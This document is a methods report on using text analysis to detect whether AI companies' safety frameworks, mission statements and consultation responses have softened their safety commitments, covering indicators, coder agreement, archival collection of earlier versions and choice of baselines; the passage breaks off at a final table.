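# Detecting softened safety language in AI companies' policy statements: text-analysis methods and their limits

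## What softened safety language means and what a text measure can show

In text analysis, a researcher counts words, compares versions of a text or sorts passages into categories, then uses the results to draw conclusions about whoever wrote it. Political scientists have long used these methods to study speeches and party manifestos, but AI companies are a newer subject. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish mission statements, replies to government consultations, testimony to legislatures, and safety frameworks, which are policies setting out what a company will do if one of its models turns out to be dangerous. Critics hold that the safety language in these documents has softened since 2023, a claim that researchers ought to be able to check against the texts.

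The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, says in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause unilaterally as certain red lines come near. Seven outside reviewers graded the companies, largely from public documents. Axios noted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers share its worries. This does not make them wrong, but a reader who distrusts the panel will want a check that does not depend on its judgment.

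In a much smaller example, OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024, after including it the year before. One nonprofit scholar reads the change as putting profit ahead of safety, while OpenAI describes it as new wording for the same goal (Gioino, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, 2026).

People complain of "softening" both when a company drops a pledge to pause and when it drops the word "safely" from a statement of purpose. The pledge is a commitment to act, while "safely" is an adverb describing a goal, so a method that detects one loss could easily miss the other.

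### Five meanings of "softened"

From here on, softening means a change in a company's text that makes its safety language less prominent, less binding, narrower or more conditional, or that moves the company's position away from binding rules. This definition covers at least five kinds of change. The before-and-after sentences in quotation marks below are invented unless a source is named.

A company's statements may mention safety less often. A company might write "We build safe models, test them for safety and publish the safety results", and a year later "We build models, test them and publish the results." Mentions of "safe" and "safety" fall from three to none. The company still promises to test and to publish, though a reader could fairly object that it no longer states what the tests are for.

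The verbs can also weaken. Changing "will" to "may" in "We will pause training if a model crosses the threshold" removes the promise. Real frameworks contain such edits. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that Google DeepMind had replaced a statement that its safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) "will be updated" with one that it "may be updated if deemed necessary". They also found that xAI had moved from "would" to "may". *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive framework versions, ranks such verbs by strength. "Must", "will" and "commit to" are the strongest, followed by "intend to" and "aim to", then "may" and "could", then "recommend" and "encourage". The plain present tense also belongs in the strongest group, because "We test every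 model" in a policy document reads as a standing promise.

A company can also soften a commitment by keeping the verb but narrowing what it covers. For example, "We will test every model before release" could become "We will test every flagship model before release, unless a competitor has already released a similar one", which keeps the "will" but removes much of the duty. OpenAI added a roughly similar condition in 2025, when its revised framework allowed it to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI was signalling that nothing it says about AI safety is "carved in stone". Scope can also shrink less visibly. Google DeepMind once defined a danger threshold for AI-accelerated research partly by an example, a doubling of 2020–2024 rates of progress, and later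 referred only to "historical rates", without changing any verb.

Zhu's study counts a change as material if it alters scope, the threshold or trigger, who acts, the strength of the obligation, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result. Of these, the verb shows only the strength of the obligation. Zhu considered coding the verb ladder alone but rejected it because most material changes in those frameworks alter scope, who acts, or what follows from a test result.

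Substitution is harder to interpret. Suppose "Our safety board reviews every release" becomes "Our security board reviews every release." A count of "safety" drops by one, while a count of "safety or security" stays the same. The board may be doing the same work under a new name. But if "security" now means protecting the model from theft, the board may no longer check whether the model harms its users, which would be a large change.

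Finally, a company may change what it wants from governments. For example, "Congress should require safety tests before release" might become "Congress should leave safety tests to voluntary standards." The word "safety" appears once in each sentence, and the company's promises about its own conduct have not changed. Real examples are rarely this blunt. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) compares two statements by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In 2020 Pichai wrote that good regulatory frameworks will consider "safety, explainability, fairness and accountability"; in 2025 he wrote that successful policy addresses risks "without stymying innovation". Neither sentence opposes regulation, but they differ in emphasis, and a reader has to judge that difference.

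### Why a study must choose one

These changes can occur separately. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted 64 uses of "safe" and its variants in OpenAI's web articles from 2022 and 687 in those from 2024, a period in which critics were already complaining of softening. If a company changes "We will test for safety" to "Safety matters to us, and our safety team may test for safety", it mentions safety three times instead of once but no longer commits to testing.

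Even a study that reads commitments one by one has to decide how to count changes that strengthen a commitment in one way and weaken it in another. Zhu reports that 75% of 306 traced changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. That figure includes 54 mixed changes, such as a wider scope with a weaker verb, which the coding rules count as weakened. Without them the share is 70%. The 306 also leave out 173 commitments that were new in the later version. Adding those to the total and counting each as a strengthening would bring the share of weakened commitments to slightly under half. That would probably be too generous, since a new promise to "consider" something hardly makes up for a deleted promise to do it. Still, the 75% shows only that most existing commitments that changed got weaker, not that the frameworks got weaker overall.

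So the choice of meaning comes before the choice of method. The table pairs each meaning with the method that suits it best.

| What changed | Best-suited method | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer mentions | Dictionary count | Counts words from a fixed list, relative to the length of the text |
| Weaker verbs | Diff | Lists every insertion and deletion between two versions |
| Narrower scope or added conditions | Coding with a codebook | People or a large language model label passages by written rules |
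| One word replaced by another | Embeddings | Represent words or passages as lists of numbers, so that similar meanings lie close together |
| Changed position on regulation | Stance classifier | Labels a passage as for or against a named target |

The pairing is inexact. A diff will also show a deleted "every", for example, but a person still has to decide whether the deletion matters.

### From construct to indicator to inference

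A construct is the concept a study is meant to measure, such as strength of commitment. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they choose an indicator, a number that stands in for it. The inference is the conclusion they draw from that number. They can make mistakes in choosing the indicator or in drawing the inference.

Suppose a researcher measures strength of commitment (the construct) by the share of a company's promises that use "will" rather than "may" (the indicator). A framework has ten promises, and eight use "will", so the share is 80%. The next version keeps all ten word for word and adds three minor ones with "may". The share falls to 62%, and a researcher who looked only at the percentage would report a softening, although the company weakened none of its original promises. If the company instead kept every "will" but limited each promise to its largest model, the commitments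 would be weaker and the share would still be 80%.

Even a sound indicator can lead to a wrong conclusion. Pérez-Urbina labelled sentences in 14 texts by AI executives and investors, and combined the labels into a score for how far each text treats technology as the answer to social problems. Pichai's score rose sharply between 2020 and 2025. But the earlier text is titled "Why Google thinks we need to regulate AI" and the later one has "A golden age of innovation" in its title, and Pérez-Urbina warns that such differences may reflect a text's purpose, audience or venue rather than a change of conviction. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) likewise say that their scores measure what a policy text emphasises, not whether the policy would work. Wording may also not reflect conduct, since, as Stelling and colleagues point out, a company might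 tighten its internal process while simplifying the public document.

The standard advice comes from *Text as Data* (Grimmer and Stewart, 2013), which sets out four principles for automated text analysis. The first is that every quantitative model of language is wrong, but some are useful. A word count, for instance, ignores word order, so "We will pause, not release" and "We will release, not pause" produce identical counts. The second is that automated methods extend human reading but do not replace it. A computer can find the forty passages in a thousand pages where a verb changed, but a person still has to read them. The third is that no method is best for every task, which is why this report includes the table above.

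The last principle is to validate the method again for each new problem. A stance classifier that correctly sorts speeches in Congress may do badly on company blog posts, which are written differently and rarely state a position outright. The researcher therefore has to label a sample of the actual documents by hand and compare those labels with the classifier's.

### The vocabulary of checking

A token is one occurrence of a word or symbol as the software counts it, so "We may pause training" has four word tokens. The unit of analysis is whatever receives a label or a score, which might be a sentence, a paragraph, a whole document or, in Zhu's study, a single commitment. The choice of unit affects the results. Zhu also found that a company's own account of a revision failed to identify a material change 64% of the time when the unit was a commitment and 49% of the time when it was a section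 of the document.

A detector can flag sentences that weren't softened, which lowers its precision, or miss sentences that were, which lowers its recall. Suppose a careful reader compares 100 pairs of old and new sentences and judges that 20 were softened. A simple program flags every pair in which "may" appears only in the new sentence. It flags 16 pairs, and the reader agrees about 12 of them, so its precision is 75% (12 of 16) and its recall is 60% (12 of 20).

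- Precision is the share of flagged items that are right: 12 out of 16, or 75%. The four false alarms might include "The model may make mistakes", or a report dated in May.
- Recall is the share of true cases that the program found: 12 out of 20, or 60%. It would miss softened sentences that kept their "will" and lost some of their scope.

Low recall is the more serious problem for anyone trying to show that a company has not softened its language, because a program that misses most changes will report few even when there are many.

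Both figures take the careful reader as the standard, but careful readers disagree, so researchers have two coders label the same items independently. Percentage agreement is the share of items on which the labels match. It makes coders look more consistent than they are whenever one label is much more common than the other. Suppose each coder marks 5 of the 100 pairs as softened, but only 2 of those pairs are the same. The coders agree on 94 of the 100 pairs, but on only 2 of the 8 that at least one of them marked as softened.

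Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement. It divides the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected by chance, then subtracts the result from 1. Here, coders disagreed on 6 pairs in 100, and assigning the same labels at random would produce about 9.5 disagreements, so alpha is 1 − 6/9.5, or about 0.37. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, sets 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions.

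When fresh runs of a language model re-coded 249 disputed items from Zhu's study, they matched the existing codes on whether a change was material 93% of the time, but alpha was only 0.43 because nearly all of those items were material. In a separate sample of fifty items, two other models reached an alpha of 0.92 on what had happened to each commitment, including whether it had weakened, but only about 0.6 on whether the company had announced the change fully, partly or not at all. The study's coding of the direction of change is therefore more reliable than its finer distinctions about disclosure. But all of these second coders were language models using Zhu's codebook, and no other human coded the texts independently. Coders who share a blind spot can still agree with one another, so a high alpha is evidence that they applied the rules consistently, but not that the rules define "weakened"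 correctly.

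## Collecting the documents and their earlier versions

Before counting or coding anything, a researcher has to settle the corpus, the set of dated documents that the study analyses. If documents are missing or have the wrong dates, two coders can agree on every label and still reach a false conclusion. For an AI company, the researcher has to look for documents in several places.

| Document | Where to find it | Date to record |
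|---|---|---|
| Mission statement | Company website; tax filings, if a nonprofit is involved | Tax year covered and filing date |
| Safety framework | Company website, often as a PDF | Version date and effective date |
| Usage policy | Company website | Posting date and effective date |
| Blog post | Company news or research page | Publication date and any later edit |
| Consultation response | Government docket (the public file of a consultation); sometimes the company's site | Submission date and release date |
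| Written testimony | Website of the legislative committee | Hearing date |
| Oral testimony | Transcript or video of the hearing | Hearing date, not the transcript's publication date |
| Annual report or share prospectus | EDGAR, the US securities regulator's database | Filing date and period covered |

Few companies produce every type of document. OpenAI's mission statement appears in tax filings because OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and US nonprofits file public returns. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, found only "loosely equivalent" documents for Anthropic, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, file annual reports because their shares trade publicly. A private company usually files nothing comparable until it prepares to list its shares.

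Two documents from one company can also cover the same topics. Anthropic has published a Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, which it describes as voluntary, and a Frontier Compliance Framework since December 2025, which it describes as its way of complying with SB 53, a California AI law, and other regulation. If Anthropic moved a testing rule from the scaling policy to the compliance framework, a corpus containing only the scaling policy would show a deletion, even though the rule might now have more legal force.

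Documents should be selected for the corpus by type and date, not by whether they contain the word under study. Wilfley and colleagues reviewed 180 OpenAI publications, found some form of "ethic" in 31, and kept 30 of those for close analysis. Because they report how many they reviewed, readers can see that the word was fairly rare. A researcher who reused only those 30 documents would find the word in all of them and could not tell how rare it was.

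### Which date counts

A nonprofit with an extension can file its 2024 return as late as November 2025. OpenAI's 2024 return drops the word "safely", but this does not show that OpenAI changed the wording during 2024.

A company may post a policy weeks before it takes effect. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory*, a commercial tracker, lists a revised Anthropic usage policy with an effective date of November 12, 2026. The posting date matters more for a study of what Anthropic was telling the public, while the effective date matters more for a study of what its users had to obey.

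A researcher can date an unannounced edit only to the period between two archived copies. If an archive holds the old wording on March 3 and the new wording on June 20, with nothing in between, the company made the edit at some point in those 109 days. The researcher should record both dates and avoid claims that depend on a narrower range, such as that the edit came just before a product launch in May.

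### Recovering earlier versions

Some companies publish old versions themselves. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, which summarises its voluntary commitments, has a "last updated" date and archived copies for each half-year since January 2025. These copies won't show wording that the company added and then removed between one copy and the next.

The usual source for everything else is the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public store of saved web pages. For a single page, GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, recommends the "Changes" feature, which shades a calendar by how much the page changed and lets the user compare any two captures. For hundreds of pages, it is quicker to query the archive's index, which lists every capture with a checksum, a short code computed from the saved content. *Downloading from the Internet Archive* explains that a researcher can use the checksum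 to discard captures with identical content. Some irrelevant captures will remain, because a new banner changes the checksum even when the policy stays the same. The index is also more complete than the calendar, which, according to Archive-It, the Internet Archive's subscription service, merges captures taken within minutes of each other.

The Wayback Machine has large gaps. Gizmodo, citing Nieman Lab, reported 1.2 million captures of 100 news homepages between January 1 and May 15, 2025, but only 148,628 in the next four and a half months, a fall of 87%. The archive's director blamed a breakdown in some archiving projects. These figures don't show how well the archive covered AI companies' policy pages, but The A.V. Club's *The Internet Archive has been archiving way less lately* notes missing captures of government sites too, where consultations and hearings appear. Fortune (2026) reported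 that by April 2026, 241 sites were refusing the archive's crawler, including 23 news organisations, many of them worried about AI companies using their articles for training. That could affect a study that includes executives' newspaper articles.

A missing capture is not evidence that a page stayed the same. Researchers can't fill old gaps, but they can start saving the relevant pages on the first day of the project.

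Version trackers collect documents on a schedule. Researchers at the University of Bremen host and maintain a collection on generative AI, using free software from Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to online terms. The collection has followed 56 sets of terms from 12 services since November 11, 2025. A server in Bremen fetches each set twice a day, so researchers can date an edit to within about twelve hours if every fetch succeeds.

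The method, which Open Terms Archive's *Main concepts* sets out, is worth copying:

1. The software saves a snapshot of the page as it arrived.
2. It selects the part that contains the terms and strips out menus, adverts and details that change constantly, such as "updated three days ago".
3. If the remaining text differs from the last version, it saves a new version.

A researcher who finds a mistake in an extraction rule can correct it and extract every version again from the saved snapshots. The software can also import older captures from the Internet Archive.

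The Bremen collection starts too late to support claims about 2023 or 2024. An older one, Open Terms Archive's *Generative AI Contrib*, goes back to September 26, 2023 and covers 141 sets of terms from 48 services. Its web page gives an end date of December 1, 2025, but Open Terms Archive's data file shows that tracking resumed the next day, when the server moved from London to Dublin. Neither collection is built around safety frameworks, so a researcher has to check whether it includes the document they need. Both capture pages from Europe, so if a company shows Americans different terms, the collections would contain only the European version.

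The Midas Project, a group that campaigns for AI companies to keep their promises, runs Watchtower, a tracker that covers safety policies directly. It is a good source of leads, but its staff look for changes that matter to their campaign, so a study that counts how often companies weaken or strengthen their policies should work from the full texts.

For mission statements, ProPublica's *Openai Inc* page lists the organisation's tax filings from 2016 to 2024. Willison copied the mission out of each return and loaded the texts into Git, which programmers use to track changes, with artificial dates so that each year became a revision. The word "safely" first appears in the 2022 return, although the 2016 return already included the phrase "safe AI technology". A corpus that began in 2023 would show that "safely" was later removed, but not when it was added.

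### The AI Action Plan responses

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what its planned AI Action Plan should contain. Comments closed on March 15, and NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, released the responses on April 24. It has posted 10,068 of them, each with a document number, respondent, respondent type and file. They are an unusually good source because companies, trade bodies and critics all answered the same request at the same time.

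The office also edited this source. It removed duplicates and submissions that did not answer the request, and tried to remove proprietary, copyrighted and sensitive personal material. If a passage seems to be missing from a company's response, the government may have cut it. The company's own copy, if one exists, can show whether it did. ML Strategies, a Washington consultancy, noted that some respondents had published their responses before the government did.

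Official descriptions of the docket are slightly inconsistent. ML Strategies gave an earlier total of 8,755 comments. The White House (2025) announcement mentions "a seven-week span", though the request appeared 37 days before the deadline. A study should report how many files it downloaded and when, rather than repeat a total from a press release.

Most of the responses do not state AI companies' positions. *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), by the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), classed 9,313 of them as coming from individuals. About 40% of those were anonymous or under an obvious pseudonym, and around 95% concerned copyright. A word count over the whole docket would mostly reflect individuals' views on AI and copyright. IFP and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, have both analysed what the responses ask for, but a study of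 company language should first select the companies' responses by name.

### What goes wrong

A deleted page usually returns an error message or redirects to the home page. *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (People of Color in Tech, 2025) reports that by early March 2025 Anthropic had deleted from its site the voluntary commitments it made to the Biden administration in 2023. Jack Clark, a co-founder, replied that the company still intended to honour them. The researcher should save the last capture with the text and the first without it, and record the removal of a commitment from the website separately from its withdrawal.

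Edits made without notice are harder to spot because the title and web address stay the same, and sometimes the printed date does too. Only comparing archived captures will reveal them. Even an openly published revision can contain a change that few readers notice. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given extra training for a particular purpose). Fortune reported that Adler accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Researchers can start with a company's list of changes, but they still have to compare the two texts in full.

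Collecting a website all at once can assign edited text to the wrong year. Wilfley and colleagues gathered 424 OpenAI web articles and sorted them by year, but an article published in 2022 and rewritten in 2024 would still count as 2022. They describe their corpus as a snapshot rather than a complete archive. For articles that matter to the result, a researcher can use the earliest archived capture instead of the current page.

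Tags on a website can also change. OpenAI first filed its 2023 article "Planning for AGI and beyond" under "safety and alignment", and Wilfley and colleagues found through the Wayback Machine that it now appears only under "safety". A search by tag would therefore give different results depending on the day. It is safer to collect every article in the date range and record its tag, along with the date on which the researcher saw it.

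PDF files store the position of characters on a page, so software has to infer where words begin and end, and it often gets this wrong. Text extracted from the PDF of Wilfley and colleagues' article contains "fram ing" and "ethic al", so a search for "ethical" would miss some uses. A spelling checker will find files with an unusual number of non-words. The researcher can then try another extraction program, or run character recognition on an image of the page, and compare a few pages by eye. Some errors are in the source document itself. OpenAI's 2016 tax return reads "Were trying to build AI", without the apostrophe, and the researcher should keep that mistake in the stored original.

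Boilerplate is text that repeats across documents but has no bearing on the subject, such as menus and legal notices. If every page of a website has a menu link marked "Safety", a corpus of 424 pages gains 424 mentions of safety. An identical line in a large share of the files is a sign of boilerplate. Wilfley and colleagues also excluded footnotes, references and acknowledgements, which is sensible for word counts. But a footnote in a safety framework may contain the exception that weakens a promise, so it should stay in the corpus.

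Duplicates arise when a company posts the same text on its website and in a docket, or sends it to two consultations. In its *Request for Information* (2025) for a national AI research plan, NITRD announced that it would consider the Action Plan responses again, so a researcher who combines the two dockets should expect overlap. A computer can easily find identical files, but that search misses a copy with a new cover letter. One solution is to split each text into overlapping runs of five words and measure how many runs two texts share. If each text has 1,000 distinct runs and they share 950, there are 1,050 distinct runs in all, and the overlap is 950/1,050, or about 90%. A person should read any pair above a chosen level, say 80%, before deleting either text, because two versions of the same safety framework will also score highly, and a study of softening needs to keep both.

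Joint authorship makes it unclear whose language the researcher is measuring. OpenAI wrote 13 of the 30 publications in Wilfley and colleagues' corpus with outside partners, including two of the three that used "ethics" most. If the company later published fewer joint papers, "ethics" could become rarer even if OpenAI's own staff wrote the same way as before. The simplest check is to run the analysis with and without joint papers.

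A company can ask for something through a trade association that it does not ask for under its own name. IFP put industry associations and frontier AI developers in separate groups, which is the right default because an association's text is a compromise among its members. But leaving associations out could hide a change, such as a company no longer opposing a law itself and letting an association oppose it instead. A study can store association statements separately and record which companies were members when each was published.

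### Choosing the unit

A whole document is a reasonable unit of analysis for a one-sentence mission statement, but it is too coarse for a forty-page framework, where a single label would cover dozens of promises. Sentences suit a search for weaker verbs, but they can separate promises from their conditions. For example, the first sentence of "We will pause training. This applies only if our competitors do the same" looks unconditional when read alone. Paragraphs keep the promise and its condition together but sometimes mix several promises.

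In consultation responses, the natural unit is often the recommendation, a request for one action. IFP extracted 4,784 recommendations from 721 submissions by organisations. Counting recommendations gives more weight to organisations that make more of them. Suppose one company makes 20 recommendations, 2 of them about safety, and another makes 2, 1 of them about safety. Safety accounts for 14% of all the recommendations (3 of 22), but the average share per company is 30% (the average of 10% and 50%). Either figure may be useful, as long as the study states which it uses.

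Using smaller units, such as sentences, also makes a corpus look larger than it is. Five hundred sentences from two frameworks are evidence about only two frameworks. It is best to store whole documents and label each extracted passage with its document's number, so that the researcher can change the unit later.

### A minimum record for each document

The table shows a record for the mission statement in OpenAI's 2024 tax return.

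| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Tax return for 2024, from ProPublica's database |
| Document dates | Tax year 2024; filing date copied from the return |
| Capture date | Day on which the researcher downloaded the file |
| Author | OpenAI, Inc. (the nonprofit); no joint authors |
| Audience | US tax authority; also open to the public |
| Genre | Tax filing |
| Word count | 13, for the mission statement alone |
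| File hash | 64-character code computed from the downloaded file |

The author field needs a permanent company ID as well as the company's name, because names change. ConductAtlas recently recorded that xAI's terms of service now carry the name "SpaceXSI", so a search for "xAI" could miss them. The word count should come from the cleaned text, since it is used to calculate every rate per thousand words.

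A file hash, like the Wayback Machine's checksum, changes if anyone alters even a single comma in the file, so researchers can compare hashes to confirm that they are working from the same copy. A second hash, computed from the cleaned text, is also useful. If the file hash changes between two captures but the text hash does not, the company has probably altered only the page around the policy.

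## Choosing a baseline and allowing for genre and audience

A baseline is the text against which a researcher measures a drop in a company's safety language. The obvious choice is the company's own earlier writing, which works well for comparing two versions of one policy. It works badly when the documents differ in kind, because a difference in language may then reflect a change in the company, in the question it was answering, or in its audience.

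Consultation responses seem to avoid differences in genre and audience, because they are all formal public documents and the big AI companies have answered several requests from the same government. But the government chooses the questions, which affects the wording of the answers.

### The 2023 and 2025 requests

In an April 2023 Federal Register notice on AI accountability, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked the public how audits, assessments and similar checks could show that AI systems are "legal, effective, ethical, safe, and otherwise trustworthy". The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) instead aimed to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to stop "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering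 private innovation.

| | 2023 request | 2025 request |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI accountability | Priorities for an AI Action Plan |
| Form | 34 numbered questions | List of about twenty topics |
| Time to answer | 60 days | 37 days |
| Length limit | None stated | 15 pages |
| Responses | About 1,447 | 10,068 posted |

A company answering NTIA's 34 questions about trustworthiness will probably write "safe" more often than one responding to the 2025 request for ways to sustain American dominance. But both requests allowed for other concerns. NTIA also asked whether accountability measures might harm innovation or US competitiveness. The 2025 topic list includes "risks, regulation and governance" and "technical and safety standards", and respondents could raise any other relevant topic.

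In OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), "safe" and "safety" appear 11 times in roughly 2,300 words. In its answer to the 2025 request, OpenAI (2025) used "safe", "safely" or "safety" 6 times in roughly 5,000 words. The rate falls from about 4.8 to 1.2 per thousand words, but this drop may reflect what each request asked about rather than softened language. That effect is more obvious with "accountability", which appears about twenty times in the first answer and never in the second because NTIA had asked about it.

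The 2025 answer also covers more topics. OpenAI spent much of its 15 pages on export controls, copyright, data centres and government use of AI, where it had less reason to mention safety. A fairer comparison uses only the section on regulation, which is about 400 words long. "Safety" appears there once, in the name of the US AI Safety Institute. At the 2023 rate, it would appear about twice, but that difference is too small to be meaningful.

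The phrase "national security" is more informative, because OpenAI used it six times in those 400 words and not at all in its 2023 answer. But this phrase, too, has a source outside the company. The executive order behind the Action Plan lists national security among its three aims, and OpenAI quoted that sentence on the first page of its response.

The request explains less of the change in what OpenAI wanted. In 2023 the company supported registration and licensing for future generations of the most capable models, although NTIA hadn't mentioned licensing in any of its 34 questions. In 2025 it proposed that companies work with the government "on a purely voluntary and optional basis" and gain protection from some state laws. The White House had invited views on regulation, so OpenAI could have asked for licensing again. The two answers can't show whether it had changed its mind or had judged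 that this administration would never agree.

Anthropic's answers suggest companies had some choice. Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) called for mandatory external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave, before developers release advanced systems. Anthropic (2025) still said developers "should be required" to test their systems, but only if there is evidence of critical national security risks. That is more conditional than its 2023 position but firmer than OpenAI's 2025 position. Both companies were answering the same request in 2025, so the request can't explain the difference between them.

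Anthropic also changed how it introduced itself, from "an AI safety and research company" in 2023 to "a leading frontier AI model developer" in 2025. The rest of the sentence, about building reliable, interpretable and steerable systems, stayed almost the same. Nobody had asked for a self-description, so the questions don't explain the change, but the intended audience might. A researcher can check archived copies of Anthropic's website from March 2025. If the site still used the "AI safety" label that month, the company had adapted its introduction for the White House and kept the label elsewhere.

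Writers sometimes quote the 2025 answers without comparing them to earlier texts. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites OpenAI's warning that the Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030" and Google's talk of a "global AI competition" as examples of companies echoing political rhetoric about a race. The quotations support that point, but a researcher would also need matched texts from an earlier year to show that the companies used to talk differently.

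### The same company addressing different readers

A company may word the same point differently for different readers on the same day. OpenAI dated its Action Plan submission March 13, 2025, and posted a summary on its website that day. In the submission it described "freedom of intelligence" as the freedom to access and benefit from "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. On the website, OpenAI (2025) wrote "AI as it advances" instead. A researcher who compared this web page with an older submission might conclude that OpenAI was playing down AGI, when it had used the term in a letter to the White House the same day. (OpenAI could also have edited the web page later, which an archived copy would show.)

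Anthropic's submission opens by supporting efforts to strengthen "America's dominance and leadership". Its public post about the same recommendations opens with the claim that they would prepare the country for the economic benefits and security implications of powerful AI. The company's 2023 submission and public post were closer to each other. The post, *Charting a path to AI accountability*, repeats almost word for word the submission's complaint that no robust process exists for evaluating advanced AI.

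Posts and submissions by the same company, on the same subject and date, are worth collecting because comparing them gives a direct estimate of how much the wording depends on the reader and the format. If they differ as much as the company's 2023 and 2025 texts do, the change over time is weak evidence of softening.

A US share prospectus has to describe the main risks to the business, and lawyers draft that section partly to protect the company if investors later sue. An AI company's first prospectus is therefore likely to mention harm and misuse more often than its blog does, so adding it to the corpus could hide a softening in the company's other documents.

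Softened language can also be hard to detect in documents for regulators, because companies tend to write them in the vocabulary of the law. If a state requires companies to report on "catastrophic risk", that phrase will become more common whether or not the companies have become more worried. When executives testify to legislators, the committee sets the subject. For example, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified at a 2023 Senate hearing called "Oversight of A.I." and at a 2025 hearing called "Winning the AI Race".

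### Anthropic's private bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had circulated confidentially in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if it could foresee severe harm in the immediate future, defined as more than 50 people dead or badly hurt, or losses above $1 billion. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and AI companies could pay them if payment didn't depend on the results. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

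Anthropic's draft AI bill angered safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, another federal AI bill, and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described a company long seen as promoting safety that now had to defend itself.

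Anthropic replied that the bill represented the proposals in its Advanced AI Framework, which it had been promoting to federal and state lawmakers since June. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company also agreed to rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

Comparing counts of safety words in the bill and in Anthropic's public essays would be useless, because a bill consists mostly of definitions, thresholds and duties, and even a strict one can contain few expressions of concern. A researcher has to compare provisions instead, and the right baseline depends on the accusation.

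If the accusation is that Anthropic asks for less in private than in public, the baseline is the Advanced AI Framework. The researcher would compare the terms in the framework and the private bill on when the government may block a model, who pays the evaluators and what happens to state laws. If the terms match, the company's reply is correct. If the framework doesn't limit the government to "imminent" risks, for example, the private bill added a condition the public had not seen.

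Hashim's comparison with the FRONTIER Act is good for judging whether the bill is weak, because both are federal bills written for Congress. It can't show that Anthropic has softened, since the FRONTIER Act was never Anthropic's position.

The researcher needs an earlier Anthropic proposal as a baseline. One candidate is Anthropic's 2023 answer to NTIA, which proposed that if a model exceeded a risk threshold and the safeguards were insufficient, deployment should halt and regulators should be notified. It did not require the harm to be imminent, so the 2026 trigger looks narrower. But the earlier text was an outline for an agency that cannot pass laws, and Anthropic had not yet said where the threshold should lie. A vague proposal can easily look stronger than a specific one because nobody has had to write down its exceptions.

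Leaks are also a poor basis for comparing companies. If a researcher compared Anthropic's private draft with OpenAI's public statements, Anthropic might look worse only because someone gave its draft to a reporter. But a study of public texts will miss anything that companies ask for only in private.

### When everyone's vocabulary changes

Some words become rarer because governments rename institutions and events. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) lists several cases. The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in early 2025, and later that year the US replaced its AI Safety Institute with a body called CAISI. The theme of the international AI summits went from "Safety" at Bletchley in 2023 to "Action" in Paris in 2025 and "Impact" in Delhi in 2026. Seth and Sankarapu say each change had an independent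 cause, but they see a common shift away from checking models for catastrophic risks before release.

A name change can look like softened language in a word count. If a company promises the UK AI Safety Institute early access to its models and later updates the name to the UK AI Security Institute, the count of "safety" falls by one even though the promise hasn't changed.

Counting words inside proper names can also hide softened language. In the first seven pages of Anthropic's 2025 answer, "safety" appears three times in the running text and notes, always in the name of an institute or a report. A raw count would wrongly include these names as the company's own safety language.

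The newest example affects the word "AI" itself. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" for all AI, without changing the legal definition, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Companies that write to those agencies may adopt the term. If they do, the order would cause an apparent fall in mentions of "AI safety", because a search for that phrase would miss "Super Intelligence safety". The order could also cause an apparent rise in concern about extreme risks if a researcher counted "superintelligence" as a sign of that concern, since other writers use the word for AI far beyond human ability.

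Before counting, a researcher can replace the names of institutes, summits and laws with a neutral marker, and treat "AI" and the official use of "Super Intelligence" as one term. The researcher should report the count with and without these changes, so readers can see whether the result depends on them.

Shared changes can still be meaningful. Governments chose the new names for reasons, and companies may have encouraged them. If officials and companies all stop talking about safety at the same time, safety has become less prominent. Subtracting the shared change shows only whether the companies changed more than everyone else.

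### What each baseline controls for

| Baseline | What it controls for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
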